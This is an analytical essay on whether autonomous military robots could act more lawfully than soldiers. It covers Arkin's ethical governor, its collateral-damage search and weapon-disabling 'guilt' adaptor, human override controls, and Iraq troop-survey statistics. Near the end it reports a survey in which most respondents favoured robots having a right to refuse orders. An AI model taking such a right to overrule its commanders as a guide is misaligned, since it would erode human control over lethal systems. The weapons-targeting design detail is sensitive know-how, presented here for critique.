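# Building machines that act more ethically than people rather than perfectly, and testing whether they do

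## The goal of beating humans, and the terms it uses

Machine ethics studies how to make a machine's own behaviour ethically acceptable, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use it. One aim within the field is to build a machine that does wrong less often than people do in the same task, even if it still errs. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, stated this better-than-human goal for robots in war. They wrote that an ethically infallible machine, one that makes the right decision in every case, ought not to be the goal now, "if it is even possible". They argued that the practical goal should be a machine that "performs better than humans do on the battlefield", above all by reducing unlawful behaviour.

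Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University wrote the report for the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for it. They presented it as a preliminary investigation that should help guide research on military robots, not hold it back. Most military robots were then semi-autonomous at best. The Air Force's Predator drone, for example, made some navigational decisions by itself, but a human operator made every decision to strike. The goal therefore applied mostly to machines that nobody had yet built.

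Lin and colleagues credit the idea to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Arkin published a technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, in 2007, and Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reprinted part of its conclusions. In a passage quoted by the blog Lemonodor (2008), he did not expect an unmanned system to be perfectly ethical in battle, but he was convinced that such systems "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". In a later article, drawn mainly from his 2009 book on the subject, he presented the idea as a hypothesis that rested partly on technical advances he foresaw. Lin and colleagues turned Arkin's prediction about what machines can do into a recommendation about what engineers should aim for. One could accept the recommendation while doubting the prediction.

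The standard also varies between formulations. Arkin compares machines with what soldiers are capable of, which, read literally, means the best conduct people can manage. Lin and colleagues first ask for machines that do better than soldiers actually do. In their conclusions they ask only for robots "that can act at least as ethically as human soldiers", and when they discuss a robot that might mistake a running child for an attacker, they suggest that performing no worse than a soldier may be "good enough for the moment". A machine that exactly matched the average soldier would meet only the last two of these four standards. Lin and colleagues call the standard low, given how often soldiers behave unlawfully, but they also describe the challenges of meeting it as "daunting".

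### What counts as unlawful

Lin and colleagues call an act "unlawful" if it violates the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, many of them in the Geneva and Hague Conventions. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may fight in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law, or looser if a commander gets them wrong. Lin and colleagues mention orders that permit attacks across the border of a country with which the United States is not at war, which would arguably break the laws of war.

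Distinction, which Lin and colleagues call discrimination, is one of the two duties under the laws of war that matter most for a machine. It requires telling legitimate targets from civilians and aiming only at legitimate targets. This is hard for both soldiers and robots because some insurgents pose as civilians, and because fighters who have surrendered, or whose wounds keep them from fighting, are no longer legitimate targets.

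Proportionality is the duty not to use force whose expected harm is excessive for its legitimate purpose, though the exact test differs between war and policing. In the authors' example, an army may use artillery shells to drive an enemy from a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon that destroys all life within 100 square kilometres. They found it easy to imagine robots that use no more force than soldiers would, and so pass what they call a "military Turing test", but they thought distinction was trickier.

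Under this definition, a soldier who breaches an unusually strict order and a soldier who shoots a prisoner have both acted unlawfully, though only the second has committed a war crime. The number of unlawful acts therefore depends partly on how strict the orders were, so a fair comparison between people and machines would have to hold the orders constant.

### Lawful conduct, ethical conduct and good outcomes

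"Better than humans" can mean that a machine obeys the law more often, that it acts more ethically, or that its actions have better results. Lin and colleagues switch between these meanings with little warning, though cases in their own report show how far the meanings can diverge.

The first case is a lawful act with a bad outcome. Civilian doctors, cooks and janitors work on military bases. The doctrine of double effect, which the paper places at the centre of both the laws of war and the rules of engagement, allows an army to attack a base even though some of these civilians may die. The army must aim only at the military target, the civilian deaths must not be the means to victory, the military gain must be large enough, and the attackers must try to limit the harm, for instance by striking when few civilians are there.

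Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. A standard objection is that an unethical act can have the best outcome. Executing an innocent person, for example, might prevent a riot that would have killed several others, but it would still be an injustice.

The gap between law and ethics is harder to illustrate from the report, because its best example has to be adjusted. A commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding, and the robot's through-wall sensors detect many children inside. As far as the commander knows, the order is legitimate. In the original version, the robot refuses because its rules of engagement require it to minimise civilian casualties, so the lawful choice is also the ethical one. But suppose the insurgents are so important that the expected deaths do not count as excessive, and the rules allow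 the attack. The attack may then be lawful, but many people would still think it wrong.

Because of these gaps, meeting the 2008 goal might not reduce civilian deaths. A robot force that broke fewer rules than a human one could still kill more civilians if it carried out more attacks within the rules. Measured by violations alone, that would count as an improvement.

### Why the law stands in for ethics

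Lin and colleagues chose the law largely by ruling out the ethical theories that a programmer might try to encode. Fixed rules of duty can lead to terrible results in unforeseen situations. Their example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. A criminal could get around this law by having one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it, because no single robot could recognise the harm. Utilitarianism requires a calculation of consequences that even the fastest computer could not complete in time. A robot that learned only by trial and error would have no guidance in a situation unlike its training. Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid of rules and learning, meant to give the robot the character traits of a good soldier, but they judged the software of 2008 too weak for this or any of the other theories.

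Armies already worked within a legal framework of written laws of war and rules of engagement, whereas there was no clear specification of moral behaviour in general and no agreement on whose morality to implement. The proposal was therefore to program the laws, and the rules for each mission, into the robot "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". On this account, engineers could set aside disputes about relativism, general moral principles and how morality relates to legality. The first robots would also have narrow jobs, such as patrolling a border, so nobody would have to write rules for every situation in life.

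When the authors recommend this proxy, they write that the laws and rules "make clear what actions are legal and illegal for robots", but some thirty pages later they find the same rules vague and possibly contradictory. An order to minimise collateral damage, for example, doesn't settle whether a unit may kill five civilians in order to kill one high-ranking combatant, or cause $10 million of unnecessary damage to do so. A robot may need a numerical limit, and nobody has set one. The later passage is more convincing. Law is a useful guide where the rule is plain, as with the ban on torturing prisoners, but in hard cases somebody still has to make the moral judgement that the proxy was meant to avoid.

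Researchers have since proposed a similar use of law outside warfare. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, including rules that now bind only people. For example, an AI system marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims, even if the law of fraud did not apply to it. Lin and colleagues chose law mainly because it was available and easier to program, but Kolt and colleagues put more weight on its legitimacy. In a democracy, law ideally comes from public and accountable procedures, whereas private companies write most of the specifications that shape today's AI systems. Courts can also decide whether an act was lawful when people cannot agree whether it was right.

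They call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other approaches should supplement, and warn that legal concepts made for humans, such as intent, may not suit AI systems. This would be a particular problem for the 2008 proposal, because the doctrine of double effect depends on what the attacker intends.

### What kind of machine the goal requires

By 2020, machine ethics had produced a modest number of designs. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines that met its criteria, the most important being that ethical behaviour was the main focus. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether the field has a coherent subject. It raises the concern that weak versions of machine ethics credit a machine with "having an ethics" on grounds that would not normally be enough, while strong versions, about artificial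 moral agents, may describe nothing that currently exists. The better-than-human goal avoids much of this difficulty because it calls for a record of conduct, which a machine can have without having a moral mind.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), supplied the usual vocabulary for the differences among such machines. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design; a cash machine that must pay out the right sum is one of his examples. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, but also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. (His fourth and weakest kind, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences,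 down to a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.)

Moor thought that research should aim for explicit agents and that full agents were too ambitious for now. He added that robots, like people, need not be perfect to be ethically competent. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines "agent", which leaves it debatable whether an autopilot is one.

In Moor's scheme, a robot that represented the laws of war internally and applied them to new situations would be an explicit agent. A robot whose designers had foreseen every option and fixed each response in advance, which Lin and colleagues call operational morality, would be closer to an implicit agent. Either could meet the 2008 goal. But Lin and colleagues expected that robots with more autonomy in more complex surroundings would face situations their designers could not foresee, and would need some capacity to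 assess moral considerations for themselves.

Lin and colleagues define autonomy as a machine's capacity, once someone has activated it, to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods and in at least some areas of operation. This means much less than autonomy does in moral philosophy, since it does not require free will or moral responsibility. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation. The Navy's Phalanx, a last line of defence against incoming missiles, already seemed to Lin and colleagues to work this way in 2008.

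There are three main positions on what to ask of such machines. Arkin, like Lin and colleagues, holds that the aim for now should be a machine that does wrong less often than people in the same work, not a perfect one. Others want designers to build machines on correct ethical principles, and Tolmeijer and colleagues report that some authors would not let a machine act autonomously where there is no consensus on the most ethical course. A third group holds that even a better record than people's would not justify letting machines use force. This fits Moor's more general point that people's values may give them good reason to keep a decision for themselves even when a robot is competent to make it.

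## The case for measuring machines against human conduct

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues from the failings of soldiers to a programme of research. Lin and colleagues repeat much of his reasoning and add fatigue to the list of failings. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. The causes include fear, anger, fatigue and the wish to stay alive.
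3. A machine can lack these causes, and may sense more than a soldier can.
4. So a machine could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.
5. Fewer violations would mean fewer civilians killed.
6. So the goal is worth pursuing, even if the machine still makes mistakes.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are empirical claims about war, and premises 3 and 4 are empirical forecasts. Premise 6 is a moral premise, which assumes that saving some civilians justifies building a weapon that may wrongly kill others. Counting violations could not establish that.

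Arkin (2015) later went further, writing that a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons would ignore "the moral imperative to use technology" against atrocities and mistakes. He says Human Rights Watch considers precision-guided munitions a moral imperative in cities, and suggests that a similar imperative might apply to autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because guidance makes a bomb more likely to hit the target a person chose, whereas an autonomous weapon could choose the wrong target and hit it precisely.

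In the same article he says he is "not averse to a ban" if it proves impossible to reduce civilian casualties this way, and he supports a moratorium until researchers know whether it is possible. Arkin (2020) is firmer in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, where he argues that governments should ban the technology if it cannot reduce collateral damage, and that nobody should release it into war before it has shown a humanitarian benefit. But he sets no date or test for deciding that the goal has failed, so it is hard to see what evidence would lead him to support the ban. In 2015 he even wrote that if AI researchers declared the goal unreachable, he would take them to mean that artificial intelligence in general was unreachable.

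Arkin's 2008 goal was defined by unlawful acts, but by 2020 the test had also changed, and he was asking whether machines cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do. Premise 5 is supposed to connect the two measures, but lawful conduct does not guarantee good outcomes.

### Why machines might do better

Arkin gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice it. It may carry better sensors, such as wall-penetrating radar and acoustic or seismic detectors. Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement. It need not share the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, known as "scenario fulfilment", which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Before firing, it can combine information from many sources faster than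 a person could. And in a mixed team it could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, which might deter them.

These are reasons to think such a machine is possible, and Arkin says he expects the improvement "despite the current state of the art". He leaves open some "daunting problems", including perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants. That leaves a large gap between premises 3 and 4, because a robot with no fear and excellent radar will still kill civilians if it cannot identify them.

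Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on an international relations blog, makes this objection. The blogger says the most advanced artificial agents are about as intelligent as ants, a comparison that is badly out of date. The more durable point is that removing fear does not give a machine judgement, and that engineers cannot train a machine to find the right action if people cannot identify it themselves. Arkin could answer that his robots only need to follow the law in narrow missions, and the post does not address that answer because the blogger explicitly sets legal compliance aside.

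Arkin's account of why troops commit war crimes also includes several causes besides emotion. He lists revenge, frustration and the youth of the troops, but also weak leadership after high turnover in the chain of command, unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure to produce a high body count. That pressure wouldn't affect a machine, but it would affect the officers who set the machine's targets and rules. Replacing the soldier also wouldn't make an unclear order clearer. Premise 2 is therefore true as stated but incomplete, and the machine removes only some of the causes.

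Some human weaknesses may even protect civilians. Arkin cites a US Army study of 400 men in the Second World War as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight. Only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. If the figure is right, this reluctance to shoot may also have reduced unlawful killings, and a machine would have to be designed to show the same restraint.

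Lin and colleagues consider the human standard low, but still call it "a profoundly important hurdle to clear". They also ask why machines should have to meet a standard of target discrimination that soldiers do not meet. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection. But using human conduct as the standard for deployment requires a human baseline, meaning a measured record of people doing the machine's task, and there is little evidence for one.

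### The Army's survey of troops in Iraq

In all three articles, Arkin cites the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It covers the fourth in a series of surveys of troops' mental health in Iraq, and the first to include questions on ethics. The commanding general in Iraq requested the survey, and the team carried it out between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben's Army press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). HuffPost reported that officials said they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat.

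In the survey's questions on attitudes, 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, while 17% of each group agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Among soldiers, 41% would allow torture to save a comrade's life and 36% would allow it to gather important information about insurgents; among Marines, the figures were 44% and 39%. Only about a quarter of each group would risk their own safety to help a noncombatant in danger. These figures come from Daily Kos, a political blog that copied them from the survey's chart. Human Rights First published the same figures for the questions on dignity and on treating noncombatants as insurgents.

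Other questions concerned conduct. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, tabulated the soldiers' answers but not the Marines'. Of the soldiers, 37% said they had insulted or cursed at noncombatants in their presence at least once, 13% said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant. In addition, 11% said that members of their unit "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6% said that members "ignore" them.

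The team also asked whether troops would report a member of their own unit. Forty-four percent of soldiers agreed that they would report one for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Fewer agreed that they would for stealing from a noncombatant (38%), breaking the rules of engagement (36%) or needlessly destroying property (31%).

### Two readings of the same numbers

Arkin calls the survey "disturbing" and reproduces twelve of its findings. The Duck of Minerva blogger reprints Arkin's list and restates several of the findings in reverse to show that most troops behaved well.

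| Question | Published survey figures | Arkin | Duck of Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed | Same figures | 53% agreed |
| Treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% of each agreed | Same figure | 83% disagreed |
| Allow torture to save a comrade | 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines agreed | "Well over a third" | "Well over 60%" would never allow it |
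| Allow torture for important information | 36% of soldiers and 39% of Marines agreed | "Well over a third" | "Well over 60%" would never allow it |
| Report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% of soldiers agreed | 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree | No new figure |
| Needlessly damaged property, or hit or kicked a noncombatant | 13% of soldiers and 6% of soldiers respectively | About 10% of soldiers and Marines did one or the other | About 90% did neither |

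The blogger's figure on dignity is wrong. Only 47% of soldiers agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and the post presents the 53% who did not agree as the share who did. Fewer than half agreed in each of the two services, so the correction makes the troops look worse on this question.

The other reversals have a subtler problem because they treat not agreeing with a statement as disagreeing with it. Warner and colleagues, who later used the same questions, describe a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some people who didn't agree may have chosen the middle of the scale, so at most 83% disagreed with treating noncombatants as insurgents. Only 59% of soldiers and 56% of Marines didn't agree with torture to save a comrade, and not agreeing is weaker than saying that torture should never be allowed. The post also dates the survey to 2005, after the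 "surge" of extra American troops, but the team carried it out in 2006, before the surge.

Arkin's attitude figures match the published ones, though "well over a third" overstates 36%. His figures on reporting comrades are higher than those in the table by Warner and colleagues, which makes soldiers look better. He implies that 55% of soldiers would report the injury or killing of an innocent person, compared with 44% in the table, and he gives 43% for needless property damage, compared with 31%. HuffPost's account is consistent with Arkin's, with a little more than half of soldiers saying they would report a killing or wounding. Warner and colleagues do not explain the difference, though different treatment of blank answers might account for some of it.

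The headline figure of 10% may also be somewhat low. Harben gives it for soldiers and Marines together, and it covers needless damage to property as well as hitting and kicking. In Warner and colleagues' table, the 173 soldiers who admitted damaging property already make up 9.8% of all 1,767 respondents. That count excludes all Marines, as well as soldiers who only hit or kicked someone.

The larger disagreement is about what to infer from the survey. Arkin concludes that it seems unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, even when trained. The blogger replies that most troops reported no misconduct in one of the deadliest ground operations in decades. That reply is sound despite the mistakes with percentages, since roughly nine in ten respondents did not report the mistreatment that the survey covered. Troops' conduct could improve a lot,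 but the survey does not suggest that ordinary people are incapable of obeying the law.

### Why the survey does not give a rate of unlawful acts

Marines' attitudes toward torture don't show how they acted. A Marine who would allow torture may never have met a detainee, and one who condemns it may have stood by while others tortured detainees. Likewise, the answers about reporting comrades describe what people expected to do in a hypothetical case.

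The questions about conduct come closer, but they count people who did something at least once, so a soldier who kicked one civilian adds as much to the 6% as a soldier who kicked ten. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many unlawful acts the soldiers committed and how many chances they had, such as searches, checkpoints or decisions to fire. The questions about the rules of engagement are even harder to convert into a rate because they are about members of the respondent's unit, and twenty soldiers might all have had the same incident in mind.

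The questions also do not follow the law closely. Cursing at a civilian may break no rule, and the published questions on conduct leave out the acts that matter most to Arkin's argument, such as unlawful killings by the respondent. When Arkin cited the survey in 2020, he concluded that civilian casualties occur "at staggering rates" because of carelessness, atrocities, anger and frustration, but the survey cannot support that claim.

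Self-reports have their own errors. Troops may hide misconduct for fear of punishment, although Warner and colleagues think that both anonymity and the somewhat subjective wording encouraged honesty. Respondents admitted only to acts that were "not necessary", which left each soldier to decide what had been necessary, and the least scrupulous may have counted most of what they did as necessary.

An older study that Arkin cites has a similar weakness. It found that among American veterans of Vietnam, all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they don't show how many men committed murder.

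The survey is more useful for premise 2, on the causes of misconduct. Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat exposure or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those without. In a later sample, Warner and colleagues found that post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted mistreatment once they allowed for combat exposure, which remained a strong predictor. This fits Arkin's view that battle itself pushes people towards misconduct. But soldiers who saw more combat also tended to spend more time outside the base, among civilians, so they may have mistreated civilians more partly because they had more opportunities to do so, and a robot on the same patrols would have those opportunities too.

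### Which humans to compare with

The usual comparison is with average troops, but the result depends on which troops are included. In Warner and colleagues' later sample, 16 of the 139 soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base (about 11.5%) had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked a noncombatant, compared with 12 of the other 282 (about 4.3%). A robot that searches houses should be compared with soldiers who search houses. It might look worse than the average for the whole brigade even if it did the job better than those soldiers.

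The comparison could also unfairly favour the machine if the two fight in different kinds of war. Arkin's 2015 article recommends autonomous weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. These missions would be in intense wars between states, not counterinsurgencies, so that the weapons seldom meet civilians. The troops in the 2006 survey were fighting insurgents who hid among civilians. Either a robot or a soldier guarding an empty strip of land could easily have a cleaner record than those troops.

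Well-trained troops set a higher standard for machines to meet. Arkin turns to machines partly because he is pessimistic about reforming human behaviour, but Warner and colleagues found signs that a modest effort could improve it. Between December 2007 and January 2008, leaders in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq gave their subordinates 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training. They showed clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what soldiers should do in similar situations. The researchers compared a survey of 397 soldiers from before the training with one of 421 soldiers three to four months after it.

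The share who said they had needlessly damaged property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who had witnessed a comrade mistreating a noncombatant fell from 8.6% to 2.9%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreatment rose from 36% to 59%. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers could not follow individual soldiers from one survey to the next. Training that tells soldiers what their leaders expect may also change how they answer a survey, even an anonymous one. But the second group had seen more of several kinds of combat, and in the wider 2007 survey longer deployments were associated with more misconduct, so one would have expected worse figures. I would not treat the size of the improvement as settled, but the improvement is enough to cast doubt on treating soldiers'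 record without the training as the best that people can do.

Whether machines count as more ethical than people can depend on which of these two groups they are compared with. If, hypothetically, 8% of robots on a similar deployment needlessly damaged property, they would have done better than the brigade before its training and worse than it did afterwards. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* identifies low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct, and Thompson and Jetly propose adding realistic ethical scenarios to high-intensity field exercises. If such measures improve soldiers' conduct, the standard for machines should rise too.

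People assisted by machines are the hardest standard for an autonomous machine to beat, because most of Arkin's six advantages do not require a machine that decides when to fire. Soldiers can use better sensors and software that combines information. Operators of remote vehicles already have no need to defend themselves. A robot that only watches and records could report violations, which would help where fewer than half of soldiers say they would report a comrade. Arkin himself suggests building systems that give human fighters ethical advice.

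The autonomous weapon still differs in its speed and in the absence of human emotion at the moment of firing, and these differences could matter. Arkin notes that abuses occur even when a human operator controls a drone, and that killing from a distance can numb people to what they are doing. An operator under stress might also ignore a correct warning, since scenario fulfilment means disregarding information that doesn't fit. But the autonomous weapon would have to outperform people who had the same sensors and advice, and neither Arkin nor Warner and colleagues measured how such people behave.

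An army deciding whether to deploy a machine should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job, given the training and equipment the army could realistically provide. Arkin wants autonomous weapons to work alongside soldiers, not replace them, so testing his proposal means comparing the record of a mixed team with that of a team of soldiers without the weapon. Even if the robot itself did nothing wrong, the mixed team could behave worse overall if its soldiers became more careless.

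## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether to fire

Lin and colleagues wanted engineers to program robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin's group at Georgia Tech tried to write such a program. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants.

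Arkin set out the design in his 2007 technical report and again in his 2009 book, and his group built a prototype that ran in simulation. It has four parts:

- The ethical governor checks every lethal action that the robot's control software proposes, before the command reaches the weapons.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the same limits into the control software, so that it proposes only permissible actions in the first place.
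- The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot after it has caused more harm than it predicted.
- The responsibility advisor tells the people in charge what they are answerable for, and handles their overrides.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) compare the ethical governor to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. They describe the ethical governor as a "bolt-on component" between the control software and the machinery that carries out its commands.

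### The rule for firing

Arkin writes P for the set of all responses the robot could make, and ρ for the one its control software proposes in a given situation. Some responses are lethal. He divides these into P_l-ethical, the lethal responses that the rules allow, and P_l-unethical, the lethal responses that they do not. A response is permissible if it falls outside the second set:

```
ρ_permissible ∈ P   and   ρ_permissible ∉ P_l-unethical
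```

The notation covers only lethal force, so moving, watching and doing nothing are always permissible. If the control software proposes a response in P_l-unethical, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ø, meaning the robot does not fire. The governor also reports to the operator which rule blocked the shot.

The governor uses a list of constraints to sort lethal responses into the two sets. The constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a written description for people, a logical formula for the software to evaluate, and a switch that turns it on or off for the mission.

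The governor permits lethal force only if at least one active obligation requires it and no active prohibition forbids it. The robot therefore leaves a lawful target alone if no order requires an attack on it. Prohibitions outrank obligations, so an order to attack convoys cannot override the ban on hitting a hospital. The governor applies these tests only if the mission authorises lethal force, there is a military need for it, somebody has accepted responsibility, and the software has identified the target with enough certainty. The governor tests proportionality last.

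### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of the group's simulated scenarios, a drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It finds an enemy convoy inside a "kill zone", an area where its orders allow attacks. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The programmers had set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor. The engagement runs as follows:

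1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is an identified enemy convoy and that it is inside the kill zone.
2. It checks each active prohibition. The relevant ones bar attacks outside the mission area, on cultural property and on hospitals, and an attack on the convoy itself breaks none of them.
3. It looks for an obligation and finds one, an order to attack enemy convoys.
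4. It estimates the collateral damage, starting with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, and trying different points at which to release it. For each point it calculates the areas in which buildings would suffer damage and people would die. It rejects any point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because that breaks a prohibition, or the apartment building, because this target justifies only limited civilian harm.
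5. It finds a release point that spares both buildings, and approves the attack. The people in the taxi may die.

If every weapon and release point had failed, the governor would have held fire.

The prototype's inputs already included what each object was and where it stood, the blast radius of each weapon, and the military importance of the target, so it did not have to recognise a convoy in a camera image or tell a hospital from a barracks. It used these inputs to work out which rules applied and where the bomb could fall.

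The programmers also supplied a table that matched a target's importance to acceptable harm. A target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The table therefore never forbids an attack on a level 5 target, although separate prohibitions, such as the one on hospitals, still apply. Arkin's group described the values as purely hypothetical. An army using the system would have to replace them with real numerical limits, which Lin and colleagues pointed out nobody had set.

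The choice of weapon is also open to question. Arkin and his co-authors say the search follows the principle of double intention, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, which requires an attacker to try to reduce unintended civilian deaths as far as possible, not simply tolerate them. But the prototype moves to a smaller weapon only if the larger one fails the tests, so it finds the least harmful way to drop the bomb without checking whether a missile would harm fewer people. In the programmers' figures, a Hellfire missile endangers noncombatants within 20 feet and a GBU-12 bomb within 2,000 feet. A missile might have spared the taxi, though in the same figures it is only 20% effective against a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb.

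Another scenario, loosely based on a real event, ends at the second step. The drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, again inside a kill zone. According to Arkin and colleagues, the governor blocks the attack because the target is close to a cultural landmark. The formula for this constraint, which bars an attack on any identified target near a landmark, is stricter than the legal text stored with it, which bars attacks on cultural property itself, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The programmers had made the difficult legal judgements before the simulation began, including that a cemetery counts as a landmark and how close is too close.

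### Restricting weapons after unexpected harm

The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. It keeps a running total that Arkin calls guilt, though he and his co-authors stress that this is only a number and the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the damage exceeds the governor's forecast by more than a set margin, the total rises. Criticism from an operator can also raise it. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

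The amount added after an attack is:

```
guilt = a × (β − θ)
```

Here β is a weighted sum of the harm done, plus any operator input, and θ is a threshold set for each robot before the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. In the demonstrations it was 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same mistake counted half as much on a mission of high necessity as on one of low necessity.

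In the group's example, a robot helicopter on a medium-priority mission drops a bomb, having predicted no civilian harm. Ground forces then report two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects serious damage to a civilian building. The calculation is:

```
0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75
```

The first term is for friendly casualties, of which there were none. The prototype evidently treats zero times infinity as zero, although it is strictly undefined. The second is for the two deaths. The third and fourth are for underestimating civilian casualties and damage to buildings, each by one step. The threshold θ and the operator input do not appear, so both were presumably zero.

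Each class of weapon has its own limit, which is lower for more destructive weapons. A total of 57.75 exceeds the limit for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off and the helicopter continues with missiles and a chain gun. It attacks a second target with a missile and again kills more noncombatants than predicted. The total reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission afterwards. In the governor's notation, P_l-ethical is now empty, so no lethal response is permissible, but the helicopter can still do reconnaissance.

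The deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the wrong estimates contribute the rest. If an attack killed ten civilians exactly as predicted, the robot would still assess it but add nothing to the total. A single friendly casualty, however, would shut down every weapon, because its weight is infinite. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, so a later designer could change them. Predicted deaths would still add nothing, because the self-assessment raises the total only for harm beyond the forecast.

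The second attack also shows that the adaptor corrects little. Losing its bombs made the helicopter less destructive but did not improve its inaccurate estimates, and the next estimate was also wrong. The full design includes a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions, but the group had not implemented it. The adaptor also depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the example, ground forces found the dead, and without their report the adaptor's total would have been lower.

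### Who can overrule the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents the responsibility advisor. Operators and commanders learn from it before a mission what they will be responsible for, and they must explicitly accept that responsibility before the robot can use lethal force.

People can overrule the governor during the mission. The negative override, which Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as a big red button, stops the robot from shooting. The positive override lets people order an attack that the governor has blocked. The advisor first displays the reason the governor blocked it, and two people must then approve the attack. Military lawyers receive a message so that they can review the decision later. Arkin hoped this review would discourage illegal attacks.

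The positive override is useful because the governor may hold fire due to a bad label or a badly written rule. But it also means the "inviolable" prohibitions bind the software and not the people in command, so an officer under pressure to produce a high body count could still make the system fire. A fair record of the system's conduct would have to include attacks carried out through an override.

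The public may want the machine's objection to carry more weight. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), summarises an online survey from the first part of the project. Of the respondents, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so these figures may not represent wider opinion.

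### Where the labels come from

Every step of the governor's reasoning depends on labels such as "combatant" or "hospital", which come from perception software rather than the governor itself. That software must give each object a label and a certainty level. Before the mission, people set the certainty required for an attack. Below that level, the robot may not fire, but it can move closer or look again, which is an advantage over a soldier who fears for his life.

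A high certainty figure is useful only if it is accurate where the robot is fighting. Suppose a robot observes 2,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will label 95 fighters as combatants, but also 95 of the 1,900 civilians, so half of the people it labels as combatants are civilians. The governor could apply every rule correctly to all 190 and still approve attacks on civilians.

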